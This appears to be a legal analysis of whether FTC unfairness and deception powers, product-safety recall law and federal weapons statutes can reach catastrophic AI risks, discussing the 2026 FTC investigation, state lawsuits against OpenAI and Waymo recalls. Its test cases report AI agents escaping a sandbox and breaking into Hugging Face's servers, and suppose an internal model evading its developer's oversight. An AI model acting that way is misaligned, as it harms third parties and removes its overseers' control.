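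The FTC's unfairness power covers acts "likely to cause" substantial injury, so the agency can act before anyone is hurt. The injury can be financial or physical, and small losses to many people can add up to substantial injury. Mass death would qualify, so the dispute is over how probable the injury has to be.

### The tractor case

The FTC's best precedent for rare but grave injuries is its case against International Harvester over gasoline tractors. Heat and pressure could build up in a tractor's fuel tank, and if something released the pressure suddenly, hot fuel shot into the air and burned people. According to Quimbee's *In the Matter of International Harvester Co*, the company knew of this "fuel geysering" and began taking steps to address it in 1958. It sent dealers a notice and revised the operating manual in 1963. The FTC filed a complaint in October 1980, alleging that the company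 had not adequately warned the farmers themselves. The Commission issued its final decision, *In the Matter of International Harvester Company* (1984), 26 years after the company's first steps.

The Commission found the failure to warn unfair even though accidents were very rare. It later put the risk at less than 0.001 percent, according to Mondaq's *LabMD opinion reverses ALJ decision articulates standard for substantial injury*. The injuries counted as substantial because the accidents could kill or disfigure people.

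In the tractor case, the low figure is the risk for each tractor. At exactly 1 in 100,000, a million tractors would produce about ten accidents, and the chance of at least one would be over 99.99 percent. People had already suffered burns, so the FTC could show that the practice caused injury and didn't have to show that it was likely to. With an AI catastrophe, the low figure is the chance that the event happens at all. The tractor case therefore gives the FTC much less support on how probable an injury must be than on how serious it must be.

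### What "likely" means

The Commission took up the second point in a case against LabMD, a medical testing company. According to Heck's *No Harm?*, a data security company had downloaded a LabMD file with the names, social security numbers and medical information of about 9,300 people. The file was available on a file-sharing network for more than eleven months because an employee had installed LimeWire, a program for using such networks. There was no evidence that anyone but the security company had downloaded the file from the network, and no consumer had complained of harm.

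D. Michael Chappell, the FTC's chief administrative law judge, ruled for LabMD. He read "likely to cause" as "having a high probability of occurring or being true", according to Cooley's *FTC Commissioners Find LabMD's Failure to Implement Data Security Practices "Unfair"* (2016). In July 2016 the Commission's three sitting members overruled him. They held that the FTC must consider the probability of an injury together with its size, so a practice can be unfair if the injury is improbable but very large. They added that the FTC doesn't need precise figures to do this, as Inside Privacy's *FTC LabMD's data security practices violated the FTC Act* reports.

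The commissioners relied on the tractor case and on the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness. Hogan Lovells' *FTC unanimously overturns dismissal of LabMD security practices case* explains that they believed Congress had approved the statement's approach, under which a "significant risk" of injury can be enough. They also cited a federal appeals court's 2015 decision against Wyndham, a hotel company whose customers had their data stolen by hackers. According to National Law Review, they took that decision to mean that a company can be liable for foreseeable harm.

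Berin Szoka, president of the think tank TechFreedom, defended Chappell's ruling. He argued that it only required the FTC to prove actual harm or its likelihood by a preponderance of the evidence, which he called a "rather low bar". That description fits most consumer cases, where somebody has usually lost money already, but the standard is very hard to meet for a catastrophe that has never happened.

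When the FTC heard the parties' arguments, Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen asked the agency's lawyer whether a significant risk of harm was itself a substantial injury or only made one likely. If exposing people to a risk is an injury, a developer causes that injury when it releases a dangerous model, however small the chance of disaster. This reading would almost remove the word "likely" from the statute, and a court would probably want clearer support for it than a 1980 policy statement.

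LabMD appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, which suspended the FTC's order in November 2016 while the appeal was pending. The court did not think "likely" could include something with a low likelihood, and it considered the FTC's reading unreasonable. The ruling was only preliminary, but the FTC lost even with the deference that courts gave agencies before *Loper Bright*.

The same court threw out the order in 2018 because its terms were too vague to enforce. It assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's practices had been unfair, so it never decided what "likely" means. The FTC can still argue for its 2016 reading in another case, particularly in another circuit, but a developer could cite this court's doubts about that reading.

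### A 1 in 1,000 chance of a billion-dollar disaster

Suppose a developer's practice creates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an event that does $1 billion in damage. The expected loss, the probability multiplied by the damage, is $1 million a year. A company that overcharges a million customers by $1 each causes a loss of the same size.

The two practices differ under section 45(n), though an economist might treat them as equally harmful. The overcharges are certain and together substantial, so the FTC could sue over them without much difficulty. The disaster would also cause substantial harm, but it has only a 0.1 percent chance of happening in any given year, and under Chappell's reading the FTC loses on that ground alone. Raising the damage to $1 trillion would raise the expected loss to $1 billion a year, but the FTC would still lose because the event would be no more likely. Under the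 Commission's 2016 reading, the greater damage would help the FTC's case, although the commissioners gave no formula for how far the size of an injury can make up for its low probability.

The answer also depends on whether a court considers one developer's risk or the combined risk from all developers. If ten developers each ran this risk independently for ten years, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 9.5 percent. But the FTC sues one company over its own practice, so a judge would probably consider only that company's share of the risk.

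Nobody can measure the 1-in-1,000 risk. The FTC could look at past tractor accidents, but no AI model has caused a mass-casualty event. The agency would have to rely on the developer's evaluations, incidents that did limited damage, and experts. The developer would hire other experts who disagreed. The industry's own warnings might help a little. Montana's attorney general has pointed out in a lawsuit that OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, have warned that getting AI wrong could lead to human extinction. But a general warning about AI is weak evidence that one particular practice is likely to hurt anyone.

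### Benefits to hundreds of millions of users

Even if the FTC proves a likely injury, it must also show that the practice's benefits don't outweigh that injury. If a model's 300 million users each gain $10 a year from it, the benefit is $3 billion a year, or 3,000 times the expected loss in the example above. The developer wins easily if the practice at issue is releasing the model at all.

The FTC would do better to define the practice narrowly, as it did in the tractor case, where it challenged the lack of a warning, which gave farmers no benefit. An AI case could target a developer's decision to run hacking tests without monitoring the agents, as OpenAI did before the break-in at Hugging Face. The only benefit to weigh against the risk would then be the money and time the company saved. Leaving out monitoring would fail the test if monitoring cost $200,000 a year and removed the whole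 $1 million expected loss, but it would pass if monitoring cost $5 million.

This makes the unfairness power better suited to requiring cheap precautions than to stopping a release. It could also lead to strict requirements if courts accepted very large damage estimates. At the same odds, a $500 billion catastrophe has an expected loss of $500 million, which would justify an expensive precaution. A judge would then be deciding a major question of national policy based on a probability that nobody can verify.

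### Bystanders

A biological attack or a failure of the power grid would mostly hurt people who had never used the model responsible. Section 45(n) covers injury to "consumers", who don't have to be the company's own customers. The patients in the LabMD file had dealt with their doctors, who sent samples to the laboratory. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), the federal appeals court in San Francisco upheld a case against a website that fraudsters had used to create cheques on other people's bank accounts. Most of the victims had no connection to the website. The case is also a precedent for holding suppliers liable for their customers' wrongs.

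Those victims were still consumers of something, such as medical tests or banking. Someone who catches a disease from a stranger on a train is not harmed as a consumer. A court might decide that this doesn't matter, because a death is an injury whether or not the victim bought anything. Or it might object that if "consumers" means "people", Congress turned the FTC into a general safety regulator without saying so. The major questions doctrine strengthens that objection. The FTC has treated small businesses as consumers, but it is harder to apply the term to other injured organisations, such as a large technology company or a government department.

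If bystanders do count, the FTC can easily show that they could not have avoided the harm, because a person who has never heard of a model can do nothing about its safeguards. The farmers could at least have left the fuel cap alone while the engine was hot, though they didn't know how dangerous it was to open it.

### Deception as the easier route

Section 45(n) applies only to unfairness, so if a developer has made a false promise, the FTC can avoid most of these problems by alleging deception. *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited* (Jung, 2026) defines deception as a misrepresentation, omission or other practice that misleads a reasonable consumer to the consumer's detriment. The claim must also be material, meaning likely to affect what consumers choose or do. The FTC (1983) explained its approach to deception in a letter to Congress. In a deception case, the agency does not have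 to estimate the chance of a catastrophe or weigh the model's benefits.

Promising safety is risky even for a careful company. Firestone once advertised "The Safe Tire". It was accepted in the case that the company had used its best efforts to make tires without defects, but no manufacturer could guarantee that every tire was free of them. The FTC concluded that the absolute claim was false, and the court upheld the agency in 1973 (OpenJurist, *Firestone Tire Rubber Company v. Federal Trade Commission*). A developer that advertised a model as unable to help with biological weapons would be in a similar position if testers then got such help from it. A claim about procedure, such as a statement that staff monitor every internal agent, is even easier to check against the company's records.

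Companies can reduce their exposure to deception claims by promising less. OpenAI's spokesperson responded to lawsuits in October 2026 by saying that no system can be perfect, and a statement like that is very hard to prove false. In the tractor case, the Commission decided that saying nothing about a hazard is generally not deceptive, so it had to rely on unfairness. A developer that keeps quiet about its poor safeguards may therefore be safer from a deception case than one that makes strong claims about better safeguards.

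### The 2026 investigation

The FTC opened its investigation of AI companies in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Ruberry (2026), in *FTC to investigate OpenAI, Anthropic for potential consumer harms*, called it the first major American regulatory action after the reports of rogue AI incidents.

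On 14 October, about three months after the break-in at Hugging Face, the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. These are compulsory requests for documents or testimony that the FTC can issue before any lawsuit and without proof of a violation. If a company refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported from a source familiar with the investigation that each demand was over 50 pages long and covered documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and privacy policies. The request for marketing materials suggests the FTC is considering deception alongside unfairness, because it could use them to compare what the companies told customers with what their staff knew. The source also said the agency planned to question top executives and to send demands to third-party AI organisations later.

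One such organisation may be METR, two of whose researchers took part in the outside inquiry into the break-in. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) named it alongside the two developers. The FTC has not accused METR of anything, and the group makes more sense as a source of evidence than as a target. Section 5 mostly covers for-profit businesses, but the FTC can demand records from non-profits too. METR's records would give the agency technical findings that its own staff would struggle to produce. Using them could also make developers more reluctant to give outsiders access, which METR's researchers already feared their published report might do.

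The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that people at other AI companies received similar demands, but that the agency would not confirm whether OpenAI's executives were among them. Also on 26 October, Anthropic published its application to sell shares to the public, warning investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. This is some evidence that an investigation can influence a developer before any ruling, though companies list almost every conceivable risk in such documents. By 4 November the FTC had announced no formal action against either company and no date for the testimony.

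Any lawsuit would need the commissioners' approval. By December 2026 only two of the five seats were filled, both by Republicans, according to Boursorama's *La FTC s'intéresse à l'IA de Google dans les établissements scolaires*. Trump had dismissed the two Democratic commissioners in 2025, which gave the White House more control over the agency. The investigation may therefore continue only as long as the president wants it to.

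### The lawsuits by state attorneys general

The states went to court faster. On 14 October, the same day as the FTC's demands, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Associated Press' *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children* (2026) reported "at least eight" suits, and Florida's, filed in June, makes nine.

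Most of the allegations concern ordinary use of ChatGPT. The states allege that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot encouraged self-harm, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. But several complaints discuss frontier risk. Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* quotes Kansas on agents that hacked other companies, and West Virginia on "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". OpenAI replied that its protections for young users are among the best in the industry and that it wants AI policies that apply to every company.

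Arkansas is suing OpenAI for $10,000 per violation, plus another $10,000 where the victim was an older or disabled person, according to *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026). The state also wants the court to stop OpenAI from testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm its safeguards work. It is asking for a ban on models that can improve themselves until the company can show they will act in line with human values. In September, Florida asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT while its own case continues.

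These requests go well beyond the usual remedy for misleading advertising, which is to stop the advertising and compensate the people it misled. A judge may doubt that false statements about a chatbot justify a ban on research into self-improving models. To support such requests, the states also accuse OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, as Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports. A public nuisance is an unreasonable threat to the health and safety of the community, so this claim can cover harm to bystanders. The FTC Act gives the federal agency no equivalent claim.

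Al Bayan's *دعوى أمريكية لكبح جماح الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that several non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco under California's law on unfair business practices. They want a court to stop the companies from developing their most advanced models.

### What the FTC can order

If the FTC wins a case, its remedies depend on which procedure it used.

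| Procedure | When the FTC can use it | What it can obtain | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative order | After proving a violation in a hearing | An end to the practice, often with required safeguards | Slow, and generally no fine for a first violation |
| Court injunction | When it has reason to believe a company is breaking the law or about to | A court order, possibly while the case is still pending | No refunds since *AMG*, and past conduct alone may not be enough |
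| Consumer redress | After a company breaks an FTC rule, or after a final order over dishonest or fraudulent conduct | Refunds and damages | Poor fit for a careless but honest developer |
| Civil penalties | After a company breaks an FTC order, or knowingly breaks an FTC rule | A fine for each violation | Needs an earlier order or rule |
| New regulation | After showing that a practice is widespread | A rule for the whole industry | Likely to take years |

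An injunction is the FTC's most useful remedy against a catastrophe because a court can issue it before the harm occurs. The FTC could ask a judge to stop a dangerous practice within days. But in *FTC v. Shire ViroPharma* (2019), a federal appeals court held that the agency must show a violation that is under way or about to happen. After a break-in, a developer could argue that it had already rebuilt its sandbox, so no violation was continuing or imminent.

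By 2025, inflation adjustments had raised the maximum penalty for breaking an FTC order from the $10,000 per violation set by Congress to $53,088. Each day of continuing disobedience counts as a separate violation, so a full year would cost about $19 million, less than 0.1 percent of the $25 billion in annual revenue that West Virginia attributes to OpenAI. Penalties can be much larger when the agency counts each affected consumer as a violation. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle claims that it had broken an earlier privacy order. But Facebook faced that penalty only because it was already under an order, and a developer without one can usually break section 5 once without a fine.

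An order also has to be precise. The FTC had ordered LabMD to maintain a reasonable data security programme, but the Eleventh Circuit held in 2018 that the order was too vague to enforce. An order to "maintain reasonable control of AI agents" would probably fail for the same reason. The FTC could instead order a developer to record all network traffic from its agents and alert a human within an hour of any contact with an outside server. A court could enforce that, but such a specific requirement would soon be out of date.

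With regulations, the FTC would not have to sue one company at a time. But according to Jung, it would first have to publish two rounds of notices, take public comments, analyse the effects and probably hold hearings on disputed facts, which could easily take several years. It must also show that the practice is "prevalent", a requirement that suits a common billing trick much better than a catastrophe that has not happened yet.

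The FTC seems to recognise similar limits in other fields. In August 2026 it proposed a policy on personalised pricing, the use of personal data to charge customers different prices. It acknowledged that Congress had not authorised it to ban the practice outright, but said it would act against unfair or deceptive uses (Arnold & Porter, *The FTC Ramps Up Its Pricing-Related Inquiries*, 2026).

### The three test cases

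In the pathogen case, the FTC has a realistic but uncertain way to act in time. The model is on the market, and the agency can demand the developer's test results. If the developer promised safeguards that its own tests showed were weak, the FTC could seek an injunction for deception before anyone fell ill. Without such a promise, it would need to prove unfairness, and a court that shared the Eleventh Circuit's doubts would probably find an attack too unlikely and reject the case.

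The FTC was able to investigate the break-in afterwards, but it could not have prevented it, because nobody was required to tell the agency about the warning signs in May. The FTC is in a somewhat better position for the next incident. Because OpenAI's agents have already broken into another company's servers, it can argue that another intrusion is likely and would harm users of the affected service. That argument would support an order for better sandboxes and monitoring, but it would not prove that a mass-casualty event is likely.

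The FTC's unfairness power barely reaches the internal-model case, because the agency would struggle to show a likely injury to consumers. The agency could act more easily if the developer had publicly claimed to have the model under control while its staff knew otherwise.

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the FTC order businesses to file detailed reports even when it does not suspect a violation. National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study* reports that on 28 October 2026 the FTC sent such orders to nine companies for its study of personalised pricing and gave them 45 days to answer. The FTC could ask frontier developers about their internal models in the same way. But the answers would describe the situation on one date, and an alarming answer would not give the FTC new power to make the developer stop.

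## Product defects and recalls applied to AI software

To win an unfairness case, the FTC must show that a company's practice injures consumers or is likely to. Product safety agencies assess the product rather than the company's practice, and a grave enough hazard can justify a recall even if few people are likely to be hurt. Their powers would therefore suit rare catastrophes better than the FTC's, but only if an AI model is the kind of product they regulate.

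### Defects and recalls

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) oversees household goods such as toys, ladders and kitchen appliances. Its rules describe a defect as a flaw that makes a product weak or inadequate, or causes it to fail (CPSC, 2019). A product built exactly as designed can still be defective if its design, warnings or instructions put people at risk.

In the rules' examples, a knife's sharpness is not a defect, although it can seriously injure someone, because the knife would be useless without it. A kite made of electrically conductive material is defective, although the material adds to its beauty, because it could electrocute someone if it caught on a power line. A garage fan that is supposed to clear carbon monoxide but doesn't start is defective even if nobody knows why it won't start. The fan is a helpful precedent for AI, since developers often can't explain why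 a model behaved as it did.

In a recall, a company corrects or withdraws products already in circulation, voluntarily or under an order. The product doesn't have to be returned, so a carmaker can recall two million cars by sending them a software update.

Three federal agencies have recall powers that might apply to AI software:

| | CPSC | NHTSA | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) |
|---|---|---|---|
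| Coverage | Articles made or distributed for consumers | Motor vehicles and their equipment, including software | Products intended for medical purposes, including some software |
| Trigger | Information suggesting a dangerous defect or an unreasonable risk of serious injury | Evidence of a safety defect | A plan to market a device, or evidence of harm afterwards |
| Standard | Substantial risk of injury to the public | Unreasonable risk to safety | Safety and effectiveness before sale; a reasonable probability of serious harm for a forced recall |
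| Remedy | Stop distribution, warn the public, repair, replace or refund | Notify owners, then repair, replace or refund | Refuse permission to market, stop distribution or order a recall |

### Whether a chatbot is a consumer product

Under the *Consumer Product Safety Act* (1972), a consumer product is an "article", or a component of one, that a company makes or distributes for consumers to buy or use. The Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Product Safety Act* calls the definition broad, with exceptions for many goods that other agencies regulate. The definition doesn't mention software.

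CPSC's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning In Consumer Products* (2021), a staff report that the commissioners had not reviewed or accepted, found no statute authorising the agency to regulate AI specifically, but concluded that the agency has authority over consumer products with AI built into them. That authority covers an oven whose AI software starts a fire, but it is less clear whether it covers a chatbot that people use through a website.

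The informal Effective Altruism Forum post *AI-Relevant Regulation* argues that many AI systems are themselves consumer products. The Act gives this view some support because it covers articles distributed for a consumer's "personal use, consumption or enjoyment", at home or elsewhere, even if nobody buys them. Many people use chatbots this way.

But "article" usually means a physical thing, and much of the Act seems to assume one. According to *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, which contains the CPSC's recall powers, a recall notice should normally include a photograph of the product. The Commission can waive the photograph, but judges owe the agency no deference after *Loper Bright*, and a judge could easily decide that Congress meant physical goods.

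Two other limits would remain even if the agency won that argument. The Act defines a risk of injury as a risk of death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness, so a cyberattack that cost $1 billion and hurt nobody would not count. The recall powers apply only to products distributed in commerce, which excludes a model that its developer keeps to itself.

If chatbots were covered, their developers would have a reporting duty that the FTC Act does not impose. A company must inform the CPSC immediately if it has information that reasonably suggests its product creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. It must also report a defect that could create a "substantial product hazard", meaning a substantial risk of injury to the public. The CPSC tells companies not to wait for an injury, and it lists test results and expert reports as relevant information. A developer would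 probably have to report an evaluation in which its released chatbot guided a novice towards a pathogen.

The standard for a substantial product hazard is also easier to meet than the FTC's test of likely injury. Either the severity of the risk or the number of defective products can create such a hazard, and under the CPSC's rules most defects could qualify if the possible injury is serious *or* likely. The CPSC can order a recall without first comparing its costs and benefits. However, it considers a product's usefulness when deciding whether the product is defective, as the knife example shows, and a developer would rely on that.

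The CPSC must normally offer a formal hearing before ordering a recall. While the case is pending, it can ask a court to stop distribution for up to 30 days at a time. If the danger is imminent, it can sue first and then issue some orders without a hearing.

The agency may not be able to try any of this. The Act provides for five commissioners and normally requires three for a quorum, though two can be enough when there are vacancies. President Trump dismissed three commissioners in May 2025, and another left that August, leaving the acting chairman, Peter Feldman, as the only member. A developer could challenge any order he issued alone. The agency had about 500 employees at the time to oversee products ranging from cots to lithium batteries, and the administration had proposed moving its work into the health department. The introduction to the CPSC's AI strategy is about how AI can help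 the agency's own staff find hazards.

### Software as a medical device

The FDA's authority depends on what a product is for. Software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect how the body works. The agency had authorised more than 1,000 AI-enabled devices by 2025, many of them for reading medical images.

In 2016 Congress excluded several kinds of software from the definition of a medical device, including software for hospital administration, for encouraging a healthy lifestyle and for keeping certain patient records. It also excluded some software that advises doctors, provided that the software doesn't analyse medical images and that doctors can review the basis for its recommendations themselves. The second condition is difficult for a large AI model to meet, because even its developer may not know the basis for an answer.

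For the devices it does regulate, the FDA has stronger powers to act before a product is sold than the CPSC or NHTSA. The maker of a higher-risk device generally needs the agency's permission to sell it, and often to test it on patients. Since 2022, the FDA has also been able to approve a plan for future changes to a device, so that a company can update its software within agreed limits without a new application each time. A similar procedure could work for AI models that change every few weeks.

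A developer can largely avoid FDA regulation by not promoting its model for medical use. A general-purpose chatbot may answer millions of health questions without its maker claiming that it diagnoses anything. The definition of a medical device is an even worse fit for biological weapons risks, because helping someone spread a disease is not a medical purpose.

### What happened after software recalls

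Regulators have more experience recalling AI software in road safety than in any other field. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States, over Autosteer, a driver-assistance feature that steers the car within its lane but relies on the driver to pay attention. NHTSA had concluded that the car's checks on the driver might not be enough to prevent misuse. The recall is a useful precedent for AI models because the defect was a weak safeguard against foreseeable misuse rather than a broken part.

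Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but sent out a software update with more prominent alerts. In April 2024, after crashes in updated cars, the agency opened an inquiry into whether the update was an adequate remedy. It noted that owners had to opt in to part of the update and that drivers could easily reverse that part.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has had a similar problem with its driverless cars. The vehicle counts for its 2026 recalls come from Dent's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* (2026), Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) and Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

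| Recall | Vehicles | Fault | Remedy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | About 3,000 | Passing stopped school buses | Software update | More violations after the update |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Driving into flooded roads | Updated maps with stricter weather limits | Unclear |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entering closed freeway construction zones | Limits on freeway driving while Waymo worked on an update | Similar incidents that autumn |
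| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entering closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving until a fix is ready | Fix unfinished |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Failing to stay stopped for police hand signals | Software update | Too early to tell |

The June recall followed at least 13 incidents in Phoenix and San Francisco. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that the cars had driven past ramp-closure signs. Waymo resumed freeway service in the summer. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) reports that Waymo's next filing listed 11 closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. The new incidents may have had a different cause, but the June recall had not stopped Waymo's cars from driving into closed parts of the road.

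NHTSA is also asking whether the school-bus update failed. Most of the violations occurred after Waymo said it had installed the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

Waymo's hand-signal recall was slow. On 8 May 2026, a robotaxi stopped for a police officer directing traffic. When passing vehicles hid the officer from view, the car moved forward and hit another vehicle. Waymo finished updating its fleet almost six months later, on 6 November, and filed the recall on 19 November.

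A software recall doesn't have to take any vehicles off the road, and a state regulator got Waymo's cars off the freeways in November. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways shortly before the company filed its recall. Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. California requires a permit for driverless cars and can restrict it. NHTSA has no such permit system, since manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal standards.

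### What a defect would be in a general-purpose model

Passing a stopped school bus is plainly a defect in a robotaxi because traffic law forbids it, even if Waymo is right that its cars cause far fewer injuries than human drivers. A general-purpose model, however, has no single intended use and no agreed test of safe performance.

Under the Consumer Product Safety Commission's regulation on defects, a knife isn't defective for being sharp, because it has to be sharp to work. A developer could make the same argument about its model's knowledge of virology, since the knowledge that might help a terrorist also helps vaccine researchers. The argument is reasonable for the knowledge itself, but a safeguard meant to refuse dangerous requests is more like another example in the regulation, a garage exhaust fan that fails to remove carbon monoxide. The fan is defective because users rely on it and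 it doesn't work, even if the cause is unknown. The agency could call a failed safeguard defective for the same reason.

An agency would still have to decide how often a safeguard can fail before the product counts as defective. In a 1975 case about General Motors wheels, a federal appeals court held that a vehicle part is defective if it has a significant number of failures in normal operation, including failures caused by foreseeable abuse. A chatbot that received 10,000 requests a day for help with biological weapons and refused 99.9 percent of them would still answer ten a day. Those answers might be useless, or one might provide the step a novice was missing, and no official standard exists for telling the difference.

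Investigators would also have trouble examining the product. At a 2021 CPSC forum, speakers warned that products that change with use are hard to evaluate after an incident. By the time an agency asks about a chatbot, the developer may have updated it several times since the incident.

### Recalling a model

If a model runs only on the developer's servers, a recall could be faster and more complete than a car recall. The developer can block a topic, restore an earlier version or shut the model down, and the change applies to every user at once. Anthropic withdrew two models for 18 days in 2026 after an export control order, so withdrawal is practical. Confirming that a repair has worked is harder. A retrained model may refuse a dangerous question but answer it when the user words it differently, so an agency would need to test the repaired model itself.

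A recall can do very little about weights that people have already downloaded. The developer may not know who has them, and users may have modified and shared their copies. If the Consumer Product Safety Act applied, the CPSC could order the developer to tell websites to stop distributing the model. The developer could also publish a safer version, but a terrorist, unlike most car owners with faulty brakes, would want to keep the version with weak safeguards. To prevent that misuse, the government would have to intervene before the weights were published.

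### Extending recall law to models

Supporters of extending recall law to AI models can point out that it already has much of what AI oversight lacks. It requires companies to report dangers they discover and lets agencies reexamine a remedy that may have failed. Sharma and Rozenshtein note in *Regulatory Approaches to AI Liability* (2024) that a regulatory agency can also act on a potential risk without waiting for an injured person to sue.

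The main objection is that recall law was designed for physical injuries from an identifiable product. After a tractor burns a farmer, an investigator can examine the fuel cap. But if a novice releases a pathogen, the model's contribution may be a few paragraphs of advice, and the harm also depends on the novice's crime, materials and perhaps other sources. Even LawAI's wide-ranging list of powers over frontier models includes no product safety statute.

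A recall based on what a chatbot tells people would also raise questions about free speech. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by two people who became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed for might be one. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed where they concerned the design of its app rather than the ideas it expressed. Both cases were lawsuits for damages. Treating AI systems as products in such lawsuits, as some bills in Congress would, would not by itself give the CPSC power to recall them.

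The objection is convincing about existing statutes but weaker as a reason for Congress not to change them. The Consumer Product Safety Act already requires companies to report an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death, whether or not there is a defect, so Congress could adopt that duty for AI without first defining a defective model. Congress would also have to apply the duty before a product reaches the market, which the Act does not do.

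### The three test cases

In the pathogen case, the CPSC has the only recall power that might apply, and it would probably lose in court over whether a chatbot is an "article". If it won, the developer would have to report alarming test results, and the agency could seek a court order before anyone fell ill. The order could work for a model on the developer's servers but would come too late for one that people had already downloaded.

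None of the three agencies could have prevented the break-in. OpenAI's agents were not vehicles or medical devices, the company had not distributed its research model to consumers, and nobody was physically injured. Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles on public roads, including vehicles they are still testing. No product safety agency can require a similar report when an AI agent being tested gets onto the public internet.

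A model that evades its developer's oversight while in internal use also falls outside all three regimes. The FDA can regulate some devices before sale, but only if they have a medical purpose. The CPSC would have no product in commerce to recall, and the developer's staff would have no duty under product safety law to tell the agency about the evasion.

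## Weapons statutes and the Atomic Energy Act applied to AI models

Product safety law is a poor fit for a model whose danger lies in its advice. Weapons law deals with such advice more directly, because it can punish people who help others make a weapon. A developer's liability for helping with biological or chemical weapons depends mainly on what it knew or intended. The Atomic Energy Act also makes information about nuclear weapons secret.

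### The weapons crimes

Prosecutors would most likely consider six sections of Title 18, the federal criminal code, if a model helped someone make or use a weapon of mass destruction.

| Section | Conduct | Mental state |
|---|---|---|
| 175 | Developing, acquiring or possessing a biological agent or toxin as a weapon, or helping a foreign state or organisation do so | Knowledge |
| 229 | Developing, acquiring, possessing or using a chemical weapon, or helping anyone do so | Knowledge |
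| 831 | Handling nuclear material without authority in dangerous circumstances, stealing it or threatening to use it | Intent or knowledge, depending on the act |
| 832 | Supporting the weapons programme of a foreign terrorist group or a state sponsor of terrorism; developing or possessing a radiological weapon | Wilful participation or knowing support; none stated for radiological weapons |
| 2332a | Using or threatening to use a weapon of mass destruction, or attempting or conspiring to | None stated for use; intent for attempt or conspiracy |
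| 842(p) | Teaching people to make or use explosives or weapons of mass destruction, or distributing information about it | Intent that the information serve a violent federal crime, or knowledge that the recipient plans one |

Some of these sections barely apply to developers. The U.S. Code's *Explosives and Other Dangerous Articles* (2022) defines nuclear material as physical substances such as plutonium and enriched uranium, which a chatbot doesn't handle. Section 2332a of the U.S. Code punishes people who use a weapon of mass destruction or conspire to use one. A developer could violate section 832 by knowingly supporting a terrorist group's weapons programme, but not by failing to notice that a customer belonged to such a group.

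### Why the developer usually lacks the required knowledge

The novice in the pathogen case would clearly be guilty under section 175. The U.S. Code's *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons* excludes protective work, bona fide research and other peaceful purposes, but none of those exclusions would apply to him. An attempt is also a crime, so the police could arrest him before he succeeded.

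Charging the developer is much harder. Section 175 covers people who knowingly assist "a foreign state or any organization", and a novice working alone is neither. The U.S. Code's chemical weapons statute is broader and covers helping any person "in any way". But in *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court refused to read that statute literally. It overturned the conviction of a woman who had used chemicals to try to injure her husband's lover, because it doubted that Congress had meant to turn ordinary assaults into chemical weapons crimes.

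A prosecutor could also charge the developer with aiding and abetting the novice, which generally requires intent to help the crime succeed. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case about a terrorist attack, the Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided Islamic State just by running services that its members used as anyone else could. The Court reasoned similarly in 2025 when it rejected Mexico's claim that American gun makers had aided trafficking by supplying dealers who sold to criminals. Developers would rely heavily on both decisions.

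Section 842(p) fits a chatbot best because it covers information. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003), within hours of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing someone posted a recipe for a similar bomb online, and Congress passed the provision four years later. The provision covers companies as well as people, and the maximum penalties are 20 years in prison or, for an organisation, a $500,000 fine. But a developer violates it only if they intend the information to serve a violent federal crime or know that the recipient plans one. An ordinary developer has no such intention and doesn't know that the novice exists.

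Section 842(p) requires knowledge of the particular recipient's plan, so knowing that some users are dangerous isn't enough either. If one user in 10 million were planning an attack, a model with 300 million users would have about 30 such users. The developer could be almost certain that at least one existed, but it would not know which users they were.

### Facts that could change the answer

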